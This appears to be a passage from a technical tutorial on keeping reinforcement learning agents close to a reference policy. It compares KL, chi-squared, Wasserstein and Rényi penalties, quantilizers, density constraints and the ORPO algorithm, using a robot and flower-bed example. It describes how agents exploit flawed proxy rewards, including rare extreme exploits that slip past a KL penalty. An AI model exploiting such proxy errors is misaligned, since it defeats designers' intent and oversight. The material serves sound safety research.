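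A regularised agent will often use this slack, because the proxy reward can be wrong in rarely visited places. Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. The reference usually takes an ordinary option. It takes a better option, worth 1 extra point, 20% of the time, and once in 10,000 episodes it takes an option that a faulty sensor scores at 10 extra points. With λ set to 1.23 for the KL divergence and 0.5 for the chi-squared divergence, either regulariser would let the agent raise the better option's share from 20% to 36% if the sensor worked. With the faulty sensor, the KL-regularised agent takes the mis-scored option 21% of the time, and the chi-squared-regularised agent takes it about 0.1% of the time. This is because the KL optimum multiplies the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, while the chi-squared factor grows linearly.

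Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* about language models that learn from a fixed set of human judgements. They use a coverage coefficient to measure how well data from the reference covers what the agent does. The coefficient is the average of μ/μ_ref over the agent's choices, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. In the flower bed it is 1.3 when q = 2% and 10.8 when q = 0.1%. A recording of 1,000 steps from the reference with q = 0.1% would contain about one step in the bed, so a reward learned from it would be little more than a guess there. Huang and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation is too weak to stop a model from exploiting such guesses. Their training method adds a chi-squared term to the KL term by changing one line of a popular algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues also favour the chi-squared divergence,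 partly because it gives them a lower bound on the true reward.

The extra strictness applies equally to harmless places that the reference rarely visits.

### Quantilizers

The limit p ≤ kq is the idea behind the quantilizer, designed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. An ordinary maximiser takes the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would probably take, and picks at random from, say, the top 10% by expected score.

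Suppose a courier company has recorded 1,000 delivery routes, and only the two fastest cross the flower bed. A maximiser copies the fastest route and crosses the bed every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the fastest 100 routes crosses it 2% of the time, which is ten times the couriers' rate. No route is more than ten times as likely as it was among the couriers, so no kind of damage can be more than ten times as common, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Taylor proves this for any cost function: the expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's if the agent picks from the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%. She also shows that quantilizing is the best strategy with such a guarantee, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the guarantee allows.

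Limiting the agent's damage to a multiple of the reference's is reassuring only if the reference does little damage. If the couriers crossed the bed on one route in ten, a factor of ten would let the robot cross it every time. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results. In that case the trusted distribution may have equally high expected damage and benefit, and the quantilizer could multiply the damage without keeping the benefit.

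Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. If a robot picks from the top 10% of moves at every step, a particular pair of moves can be 100 times as likely as under the reference, and a particular sequence of 14 moves 10¹⁴ times as likely. Capping the ratio between visitation distributions avoids this compounding, provided that damage adds up step by step. If every step in state s does damage c(s), then

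Σ μ(s) c(s) ≤ k Σ μ_ref(s) c(s)

whatever c is, as long as it is never negative. This does not cover damage that depends on the pattern of visits, as with a lawn that recovers from one crossing a day but dies after ten in a row.

A simple way to cap the ratio for whole runs is to draw n candidate routes from the reference policy, score them in a simulator, and drive only the best. No route then becomes more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the reference crosses the bed in 1% of its runs, then with n = 10 there is a 9.6% chance that at least one candidate crosses it, so the robot crosses it in at most 9.6% of its runs.

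### When the reference never enters the region

If q = 0, the maximum ratio, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence are all infinite for any positive p. Even a small λ then keeps the robot out of the flower bed completely, but it also keeps the robot off every harmless new route. Total variation stays finite and treats harmful and harmless new routes alike.

The KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, notes that it is often called "KL distance" although it is not a true distance. Here the agent's distribution comes first, so the divergence is an average over the agent's visits. If the reference's distribution came first, a robot that spent 10% of its time in a bed the reference never enters would have a divergence of only about 0.1. If the reference spent 0.1% of its time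 in the bed, a robot that stayed out would have an infinite divergence, so the regulariser would push it to keep trampling the bed. Designers should therefore check the order in any code they borrow.

Early in training, an agent often visits many states that the reference never reaches. Zhu and colleagues point out that the KL divergence may then be undefined, or may depend mostly on regions where one of the two distributions is close to zero. When the agent most needs guidance, it therefore gets little information about how to move closer to the reference.

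### Wasserstein distance and the cost of moving

The Wasserstein distance avoids infinite values by taking into account how far apart the states are. Zhu and colleagues compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. A transport plan κ(x, y) states how much of the agent's time in state x to move to state y so that the result matches the reference. With d(x, y) as the cost of moving one unit from x to y,

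W = the smallest possible value of Σ κ(x, y) d(x, y)

where the minimum is over all plans that turn μ into μ_ref.

Abdullah and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the Wasserstein distance with three policies that each always follow a single route. Suppose two of the routes run side by side and the third is on the far side of the courtyard. If the routes are all distinct, every pair of policies is equally different under KL and total variation. The Wasserstein distance is small between the two neighbouring routes and large between either of them and the third.

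The limit on time in an undesired region follows directly from the definition. If every state that the reference visits is at least a distance δ from B, then all of the agent's time in B has to move at least that far. The total cost is therefore at least pδ, and

p ≤ W/δ

The usefulness of this limit depends on the choice of cost function d. Suppose that d is the straight-line distance in metres and that the detour passes one metre from the flower bed. A robot that spends 10% of its time in the bed may add as little as 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the Wasserstein distance. A robot that spends 10% of its time on bare paving five metres from the detour adds at least 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The regulariser can therefore penalise harmless exploration five times as heavily as trampling the flowers, because d depends only on how far apart two places are.

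A larger δ does not help if the reference passes close to the bed. If the reference spends a share r of its time within δ of B, the limit becomes p ≤ r + W/δ. For example, if three of the detour's 14 steps are within two metres of the bed and δ is two metres, then r is 21%. The limit is therefore at least 21%, which is higher than the 10% for a robot that always goes straight across.

The designer can instead add 20 to the cost of moving between the bed and anywhere outside it, which raises the minimum cost of such a move from 1 to 21. Limiting the Wasserstein distance to 0.1 then limits the robot to about 0.5% of its time in the bed. But the designer has to know where the flowers are. If moving across the edge of the bed costs c and all other moves cost 0, the Wasserstein distance is c × |p − q|, where p and q are the fractions of time that the robot and the reference spend in the bed. If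 the reference stays out of the bed, this is cp, the ordinary penalty for being in a known flower bed. If moving between any two different states costs 1, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

Zhu and colleagues list several better-informed costs, including travel distance for navigation, joint movement for robot arms, and distance between learned features for images. Travel distance would correctly place two sides of a wall far apart, but the flower bed would still be one metre from the path, because the robot can drive straight in. When states combine several quantities, the cost also determines how much a change in one counts relative to a change in another. If a state records the robot's position in metres and the number of broken flowerpots, and the designer adds the two differences without weights, a broken pot counts as much as being one metre out of place. Learned features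 also weight changes against each other, but those weightings are hard to inspect.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The limits on p concern time, but an agent can raise its average proxy reward a lot by spending only a little time where the proxy reward is extremely high. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can make a KL penalty ineffective. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

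For example, suppose that the reference's proxy reward exceeds t in a fraction 1/t³ of episodes and that the agent wants to raise its average by about 10. It can collect at least 1,000 in 1% of its episodes, which the reference does in one episode in a billion. The KL divergence is then about 0.15. If the agent instead collects at least 100,000 in 0.01% of its episodes, the KL divergence is 0.0024. The divergence is roughly the agent's share of these high-reward episodes times the log of the ratio between that share and the reference's. As t grows, the share the agent needs shrinks in inverse proportion to t, while the log grows very slowly. If the reference's proxy reward exceeded t in a fraction e^(−t) of episodes instead, the log would grow in proportion to t, and either strategy would need a KL divergence of about 10.

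When errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, an agent regularised with KL divergence can achieve an enormous proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They note that the weakness is in the KL divergence itself, so applying it to visitation distributions instead of actions does not remove the problem.

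The KL limit on time in a region still holds here. An agent following the second strategy behaves unusually in only one episode in 10,000, so the average harm stays small if a single episode can do only limited harm. The penalty fails because it no longer directs the agent towards useful work. Rare episodes are also dangerous when a single one can do immense damage, as with a trading system that occasionally crashes a market.

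The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed λ is more likely to keep increasing both reward and divergence, which could still improve the true reward. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target, because the agent can then raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme while its other behaviour gets worse.

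Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the networks that score a language model's replies during training. Most of the samples looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, although one set of random token sequences was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences found nothing that would make the exploit worthwhile. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 and the KL divergence by more than 13. The models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Besides light tails, the positive result for KL requires errors that are independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to violate this.

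One remedy is to bound the proxy reward. The courtyard robot's reward of −1 per step has no extreme values to exploit, and researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped changes in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can hide real differences between extreme outcomes. A trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Another remedy is to use a stricter measure, such as the chi-squared divergence (χ²). For any reward, the agent's average exceeds the reference's by at most √(χ² × variance), where the variance is taken under the reference. (A reward of 1 in the flower bed and 0 elsewhere has variance q(1 − q), which gives the earlier limit on p.) In the 1/t³ example the variance is finite, so a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small gain. The two strategies have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and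 10 million. But with a heavier tail such as 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite and the chi-squared divergence can shrink to zero, just as the KL divergence did. A cap on the maximum ratio still works there because, for rewards that are never negative, it requires only a finite average.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a family of measures that connects these cases, the Rényi divergences:

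D_α = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ μ_ref(s) ( μ(s) / μ_ref(s) )^α

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the maximum ratio. Raising α never lowers the divergence and gives large ratios more weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for tails that fall like e^(−t^θ) with θ between 0 and 1, which are heavy enough that limiting the KL divergence does not. Power-law tails such as 1/t³ are heavier still and require an order high enough for the particular tail.

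Language model developers have nevertheless mostly kept the KL penalty. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes it as insufficiently robust and points to mixtures of KL and chi-squared as stronger regularisers. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that KL was still the most popular choice in 2026, and that many alternatives appeared in the literature and then disappeared in the next generation of models. Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

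## Setting the strength of the regulariser

After choosing a reference and a measure, the designer still has to decide how far the agent may depart from the reference. One way is to fix λ, the weight on the divergence penalty. The agent will then depart from the reference as long as the extra reward outweighs the added penalty. The other way is to fix a limit on the divergence and let the training program adjust λ, raising it while the agent is over the limit.

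The toy regulariser for the courtyard subtracts a penalty of λ times the square of the share of time spent in the flower bed. The robot then does best by going straight across the bed in a fraction 200/λ of its runs, which is half of them at λ = 400 and 5% at λ = 4,000. If the designer scores each step −2 instead of −1, the task is the same, but the robot crosses the bed twice as often at either weight because each step saved is worth twice as much. A limit of 5% of runs would have the same effect under both scores. The designer therefore has to choose a weight relative to the scale of the reward, while setting a limit requires knowing how much divergence is tolerable.

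### A weight with a guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a weight from how well the proxy reward tracks the true one. Over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r its correlation with the true reward, with r above 0. For a new policy, let g be the rise in average proxy reward over the reference, in units of σ. Let G be the rise in average true reward, in units of the true reward's own standard deviation. Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the new policy never visits a pair that the reference never visits, then

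G ≥ ( g − √((1 − r²) χ²) ) / r

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two visitation distributions.

For example, suppose r = 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the square root is 0.6, and the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the same gain requires χ² = 4, the square root is 1.2 and the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may still rise, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

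The proof is short. Shift and scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and call them Z̃ (proxy) and Z (true). Let e = Z̃ − rZ be the error of the proxy. Under the reference, e has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Under the new policy, its mean is g − rG. Since the mean under the reference is zero, subtracting it changes nothing:

g − rG = Σ (μ − μ_ref) e = Σ [ √μ_ref · e ] × [ (μ − μ_ref)/√μ_ref ]

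By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The squares of the first bracket sum to 1 − r², and those of the second sum to χ². Therefore g − rG ≤ √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

The designer cannot compute G but can train the agent to maximise the right-hand side. Multiplying it by the constants r and σ and dropping the reference's own score leaves

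maximise: average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

This λ is the standard deviation of the part of the proxy reward that the true reward does not explain, which is roughly the typical size of the proxy's errors where the reference policy spends its time.

The penalty is on the square root of χ². If an agent follows the new policy in half of its runs and the reference in the other half, its proxy gain g and the penalty therefore both halve. In the example with χ² = 4, this moves the bound from −0.25 to −0.125, which is still negative. Whether the bound is positive depends only on the ratio g/√χ², which has to exceed √(1 − r²), or 0.6 here. The ratio is 1 in the first example, the highest that any policy can reach, and 0.5 in the second. If no policy exceeds this threshold, the best choice under this objective is to copy the reference exactly. With a penalty on χ² itself, the agent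 would always move at least slightly towards higher proxy reward, because halving a departure would halve the gain but quarter the penalty.

A worse proxy lowers the maximum guaranteed gain, despite the division by r, because a lower r also raises the threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², a factor of 0.5 at r = 0.8 and only 0.15 at r = 0.3.

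### What the guarantee depends on

Designers can't measure r directly because nobody has written down the true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score a sample of the reference's visits, correlating those scores with the proxy, and using Fisher's transformation to get a confidence interval. With 100 independent samples and an estimate of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. The ends of this interval give weights of 0.70σ and 0.51σ, and a cautious designer would use the larger. If the proxy is a model trained on human scores, its test error gives another estimate of r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r ≥ 1 − ε, so an error of 20% of the variance means r is at least 0.8.

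These estimates work poorly for rare side effects. Suppose that σ = 1, that each step in the flower bed does 10 units of damage that the proxy leaves out, and that visits to the bed are otherwise unrelated to the proxy reward. If the reference spends 0.1% of its time in the bed, r is about 0.95 and λ is about 0.30. If it spends 0.01% there, r is 0.995 and λ is about 0.10. The lower weight is correct because trampling the bed produces a much larger χ² when the reference goes there less often. For an agent that spends 2% of its time in the bed and otherwise matches the reference, the penalty λ√χ² is about 0.18 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, close to the extra damage of 0.19 and 0.20.

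But the designer has to estimate r from a sample of the reference's behaviour. If the reference spends 0.01% of its time in the bed, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 scored steps includes none there. If the proxy is accurate everywhere else, such a sample gives an estimated correlation of exactly 1, Fisher's interval shrinks to a single point, and the formula gives λ = 0. Sampling can reveal the proxy's common errors but will usually miss the rare ones.

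If the reference never enters the bed, r really is 1 and the formula gives λ = 0. The theorem remains true only because it excludes policies that go where the reference never goes. With λ = 0, the training objective does not enforce this exclusion, so a designer worried about such places needs a positive λ whatever the estimate of r.

The bound can also be too pessimistic to be useful. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards without going anywhere new, yet no policy has a bound above zero. Here is their construction for r = 0.5:

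| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference's share | Better policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Outcome C occurs by chance, and when it doesn't, the agent chooses between A and B. Always choosing A raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by g = 0.41. But χ² is 2/3, so the bound is −0.6. For the bound to be positive, g/√χ² would have to exceed 0.87, and it is only 0.5. An agent trained with the theorem's weight would keep choosing B half the time. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct an environment where the bound is positive and the policy that maximises it is optimal for the true reward, so designers must test whether a workable λ exists in their own environment.

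### Training against the worst reward with the same correlation

The bound in Theorem 5.1 is looser than necessary. Liu and colleagues consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They find the worst reward function with Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument gives the same answer.

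Split the standardised true reward into two parts:

Z = r Z̃ + √(1 − r²) E

E has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy under the reference, but is otherwise unknown. The agent's departure from the reference, μ/μ_ref − 1, also splits into two parts. The part in line with the proxy reward has size g. By Pythagoras's theorem, the remainder has size √(χ² − g²), because the whole departure has size √χ². The worst possible E is the one that gives low reward exactly where this remainder puts extra time. It lowers the agent's average by the full size of the remainder, so

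G ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

In the first example, with r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the difference χ² − g² is zero. The max-min bound is 0.8, compared with 0.5 from Theorem 5.1, and it equals the exact gain because E has no effect. In the second example, where χ² = 4, the bound rises only from −0.25 to −0.24. Both bounds become positive at the same point, when g/√χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). The max-min bound therefore guarantees a larger gain for policies that already pass the test, but no additional policies pass.

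The max-min objective also makes the weight respond much more to r. Dividing the bound by r gives a weight of √(1 − r²)/r on the remainder. Here are both weights as multiples of σ:

| r | Weight from Theorem 5.1 | Max-min weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Liu and colleagues note that the first formula covers such a narrow range that changing r hardly affects the trained policy. With their own objective, the choice of r made a large difference. In the tomato game, where the reference scored 5.96 on the true reward, their agent scored 8.24 when trained with r = 0.4 but only 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.16 with r = 0.7. They attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution, but the most cautious agent would copy the reference and score about 6, so training must also have failed to find the optimal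 policy for their objective.

Liu and colleagues chose r by training at several values and keeping the policy with the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward, which a designer would not have, though Laidlaw and colleagues had used it to pick their best weights. But the method tends to favour high values of r, because fewer reward functions fit a higher correlation and the worst case therefore usually becomes milder. In the diabetes simulator it selected r = 0.9, although r = 0.8 gave better true reward. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a moderate value when there is no other information, around 0.3 to 0.4 in their tests.

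### The weight as a measure of protection

The link between regularisation and worst-case rewards is not specific to correlation. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove it for any convex penalty Ω on the visitation distribution:

max over μ of [ average R − λΩ(μ) ] = min over R′ of [ best achievable average R′ + cost of changing R to R′ ]

On the right, an imaginary adversary replaces the reward R with R′ to make the agent's best score as low as possible, but incurs a penalty of λΩ\*((R − R′)/λ) for the change. Here Ω\* is the convex conjugate of Ω, a function that Ω determines. Husain and colleagues show that the regularised policy is an optimal policy for the adversary's final choice of reward. Raising λ lowers the penalty for any given change, so the agent prepares for larger ones.

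Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe which reward changes a regularised policy is robust to. For any change in this set, the policy's average reward after the change is at least its regularised score before it. Their conjugate for the KL divergence yields a useful formula for the flower bed. If each step in the bed does damage c that the proxy leaves out, and the reference spends a share q of its time there, then

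average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − λ KL − λq(e^(c/λ) − 1)

The last term is the damage that the regularised score might fail to cover. With q = 0.1% and λ = 1, it is 0.15 for c = 5 but 22 for c = 10, which makes the guarantee worthless. Doubling λ to 2 reduces the term for c = 10 to 0.29. As a rule of thumb, a KL weight of λ protects against hidden damage of up to about λ log(1/q) per step, or 6.9λ for this reference. A designer who can guess the worst plausible damage per step can use this rule to choose λ.

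The penalty λ√χ² protects the agent against an even simpler set of reward changes, namely all those with mean 0 and standard deviation at most λ under the reference. This is why λ in Theorem 5.1 matches the typical size of the proxy's errors. A designer can also start from a set of plausible rewards and derive the regulariser from it, since *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows that planning for uncertain rewards is a form of regularisation. None of these results shows that the true reward is in the set.

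### A hard limit and a price that rises

Setting a limit is sometimes easier than choosing a weight. In *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) let the designer set a minimum and a maximum for how often the agent visits each state. They measure this by the density ρ(s), the expected discounted number of visits, which equals μ(s)/(1 − γ). In one experiment, simulated electric vehicles crossed Manhattan on a map with 137 charging stations. The experiment limited both the density of vehicles at the stations and the density of states with little charge left. These limits conflict, because avoiding low charge means spending longer at the stations. Their method kept to the station limits, while three methods that constrain an expected total cost broke them.

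The method relies on a duality between densities and Q functions. A Q function gives the expected discounted return from taking an action in a state and then following the policy. Averaging it over the starting states and first actions gives the same return as adding up density times reward. Qin and colleagues prove that a maximum on a state's density corresponds to a surcharge on that state's reward in the Q function. A minimum corresponds to a bonus. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the agent, as long as another step keeps the surcharges up to date:

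1. Train the agent on the reward minus the surcharge u(s) for each state, plus any bonus.
2. Run the agent and measure its density ρ(s).
3. Replace u(s) with max(0, u(s) + α(ρ(s) − ρ_max(s))), where α is a step size, and update the bonuses in the same way.
4. Repeat until the agent meets every limit and only limits that it has exactly reached carry a surcharge or bonus.

Suppose the courtyard robot may spend at most 2% of its time in the flower bed, which allows it to cross the bed in one run out of five. The surcharge starts at 0, and α is 15. A robot that always crosses is 8 percentage points over the limit, so each round adds 1.2 to the surcharge. The robot crosses the bed in every run of the first four rounds, until the surcharge reaches 4.8 and the detour becomes the better route. The surcharge then falls by 0.3 per round until it drops below 4, and the robot crosses for a round. From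 then on, it crosses in one round out of five.

The average over rounds is now exactly at the limit, but no single round's policy is. As with the fixed penalties earlier, any one policy the designer keeps will either always cross the bed or never cross it. Qin and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to the optimum even if each round of training is imperfect. Their proof assumes a strongly convex objective, and they suggest adding a regularising term when the objective isn't strongly convex. The toy regulariser would serve as that term here, since it gives the robot a single best mixture for every size of penalty.

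The early rounds matter more if training happens outside a simulator. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does not guarantee that the agent stays within the limits during training, and they saw occasional violations in the first iterations. Starting with a high penalty, or with λ well above its expected final value, would reduce the damage but not rule it out.

The same procedure works for a single limit on the whole divergence. After each round, the program replaces λ with max(0, λ + α(D − limit)). The designer can use the earlier bounds on time in an undesired region to help set the limit. If the reference spends 0.1% of its time in the flower bed and the designer will accept 1%, a limit of 0.08 on χ² is enough. With the KL divergence and heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit still allows the rare, extreme exploits that worried Kwa and colleagues.

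### Meeting the constraint first

If someone can recognise a particular kind of damage, training can first restrict the agent to policies that avoid it, and then use the regulariser to choose among those policies. This way, λ does not have to balance that damage against reward.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies robots whose human supervisor can press an emergency stop. The expected rate of stops is linear in the visitation distribution, so the distributions with the fewest stops form a face of the polytope of possible distributions. This face may be a single point if the supervisor stops the robot for every departure from the best policy, but it is large and includes many useless policies if the supervisor stops only one specific bad action. In a simulated landing task, the supervisor intervened only when the lander descended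 too fast near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground.

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to minimise the stop rate plus a small weight times a strictly convex regulariser. They prove that as the weight approaches zero, the solution approaches the point on the face where the regulariser is lowest. They also prove that if the regulariser is lowest at an earlier policy's distribution, the new policy never has a higher stop rate than the earlier one, whatever the weight. A regulariser that merely rewards randomness lacks this guarantee and can raise the stop rate if its weight is too large. With a regulariser centred on an earlier, imperfect policy, the lander landed successfully.

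The algorithm's regulariser compares action probabilities, so it has the weaknesses of other action-level regularisers. But both proofs also cover distribution-level regularisers such as the chi-squared divergence. In the courtyard, a gardener could stop the robot whenever it enters the flower bed. The robot could avoid being stopped by taking the detour, taking the 11-step route over bare paving, or standing still. A regulariser centred on the careful robot would favour the detour, and adding the task reward could make the shorter harmless route score higher. The designer can then choose λ solely to limit unforeseen damage.

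### Tuning the weight in practice

The formulas give a starting point, and the designer still has to search. A workable procedure for the penalty λ√χ² is:

1. Run the reference policy and compute σ, the standard deviation of the proxy reward over its visits. Repeat this if the time limit changes, since that shifts the right λ too.
2. Estimate r from scored visits and take the lower end of its confidence interval. Start at λ = σ√(1 − r²), or at λ = σ if there are no scores.
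3. Train several agents at this weight with different random seeds. For each, record the proxy gain g and the divergence χ², and check whether g/√χ² exceeds √(1 − r²).
4. Have people look at some of the agents' runs, especially the states that the agents visit much more often than the reference does.
5. Lower λ by a factor of two or so and repeat. At the first sign of trouble, go back up by at least one step.

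Results from Laidlaw and colleagues show why the search should go downwards. They trained agents at seven weights from σ to 0.01σ. These are the median true rewards over five seeds, with the penalty on state-action pairs and with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| λ | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| 0.5σ | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
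| 0.2σ | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.1σ | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
| 0.05σ | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| 0.02σ | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.01σ | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

In three of the environments, the best weight was 0.2σ, which the formula would give only for a correlation of about 0.98. So a weight well below the guaranteed one can work, because the proxy's errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way. But lowering the weight too far can make the results much worse. In traffic, halving λ from 0.1σ to 0.05σ made the true reward 40 times worse. In the pandemic simulator, the best weight tested was next to one that did more than twice as badly as the reference.

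When λ is too low, the proxy reward and the divergence usually both jump, and the agents spend time in states that the reference rarely visits, such as standing still on the on-ramp. Disagreement between seeds can be an earlier warning. In traffic, the median true reward still looked good at 0.1σ, but the standard deviation across seeds was about 30, compared with 0.06 at 0.2σ. A designer who can't measure the true reward can compare the seeds' proxy rewards and divergences instead. One seed isn't enough to judge a setting. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained five chatbots at the best KL weight they found, one won only 12% of comparisons with the starting model, while the median won 51.5%.

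The choice of measure affects how much room for error there is in setting the weight. The chatbot experiment used the same nine weights for the KL and chi-squared penalties. The median true reward was higher than the starting model's at five weights with the chi-squared penalty, but at only two with the KL penalty.

When λ is too high, the proxy gain is close to zero, the agent's visits look like the reference's, and raising λ further changes little. The agent also keeps the reference's faults, including any damage the reference does. In theory a high λ can do no worse than this, but the glucose agent at λ = σ did much worse than its reference. This is probably because training used an estimate of the divergence, and the errors in that estimate can outweigh the reward when λ is high. A proxy reward below the reference's is a sign of this problem, because copying the reference would have scored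 better.

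## Estimating the difference during training

The formulas so far assume the divergence is known. In the courtyard example, a designer could compute it exactly by writing out the flow constraint for every square and solving for μ. This requires knowing every transition probability, and it becomes impractical when a state consists of continuous quantities, such as the speeds and positions of many cars. A training program usually has only samples from running the current policy and the reference policy.

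When an environment has few states and actions, samples are enough to estimate the difference directly. Liu and colleagues do this by counting visits, weighting a visit at step t by γᵗ. Counting fails when states are continuous because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same one.

### A reward that depends on the policy

Policy-gradient algorithms, a common way to train agents, make an action more likely if the return that follows it is higher than expected. They need a reward for each step, but a divergence is a single number for the whole distribution. The program gets each step's reward from the slope of the objective, which is how much the objective changes when the agent spends slightly more time on that step's state-action pair.

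For the KL divergence, the slope of μ log(μ/μ_ref) is log(μ/μ_ref) + 1. The 1 is the same for every pair and the shares always sum to 1, so it has no effect. This leaves

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ log( μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) )

For the penalty λ√χ², the slope of χ² is 2μ/μ_ref and the slope of the square root is 1/(2√χ²), so the twos cancel:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − (λ/√χ²) × μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a)

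Both formulas contain μ, so the reward changes whenever the policy does. Suppose the reference spends 2% of its time in the flower bed, and treat the rest of the courtyard as one state. If the robot spends 10% of its time in the bed, the KL penalty for a step there is 1.69λ higher than for a step elsewhere. The difference falls to 0.71λ at 4% and to zero at 2%. At 1%, the robot gets a bonus of 0.70λ for a step in the bed, relative to a step elsewhere. The program therefore has to keep re-estimating the ratio μ/μ_ref as the robot learns.

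### Learning the ratio with a discriminator

Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. (It is unrelated to odds ratio preference optimization, a method with the same initials for tuning language models on preferences.) ORPO trains a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the agent's visits from the reference's. For each state-action pair it outputs a number d, which should be high if the pair is more typical of the agent. Training minimises the loss

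average over the agent's visits of log(1 + e^(−d)) + average over the reference's visits of log(1 + e^d)

The first term is large when the discriminator's output is low for a pair the agent visits, and the second is large when the output is high for a pair the reference visits. For a single pair, the two terms add up to μ log(1 + e^(−d)) + μ_ref log(1 + e^d). Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives e^d = μ/μ_ref, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs the log-ratio used in the adjusted reward. If the agent visits a pair five times as often as the reference does, the best output is log 5.

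This is a form of density-ratio estimation. It avoids modelling either distribution separately, and the network can apply what it learns from one state to similar ones. Each round of ORPO has six steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its visits.
2. Run the reference policy for the same number of episodes.
3. Train the discriminator on both sets of visits.
4. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the agent's visits.
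5. Replace each of the agent's rewards with R − (λ/√χ²)(e^d − 1).
6. Update the policy on the new rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy.

For the KL penalty, the program skips step 4 and uses R − λd in step 5.

The main text uses e^d in the adjusted reward, while the algorithm uses e^d − 1. The difference is the same at every step, so it does not affect which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. But if the agent can end an episode early, the e^d version gives it a reason to do so, because this version penalises even steps that match the reference exactly.

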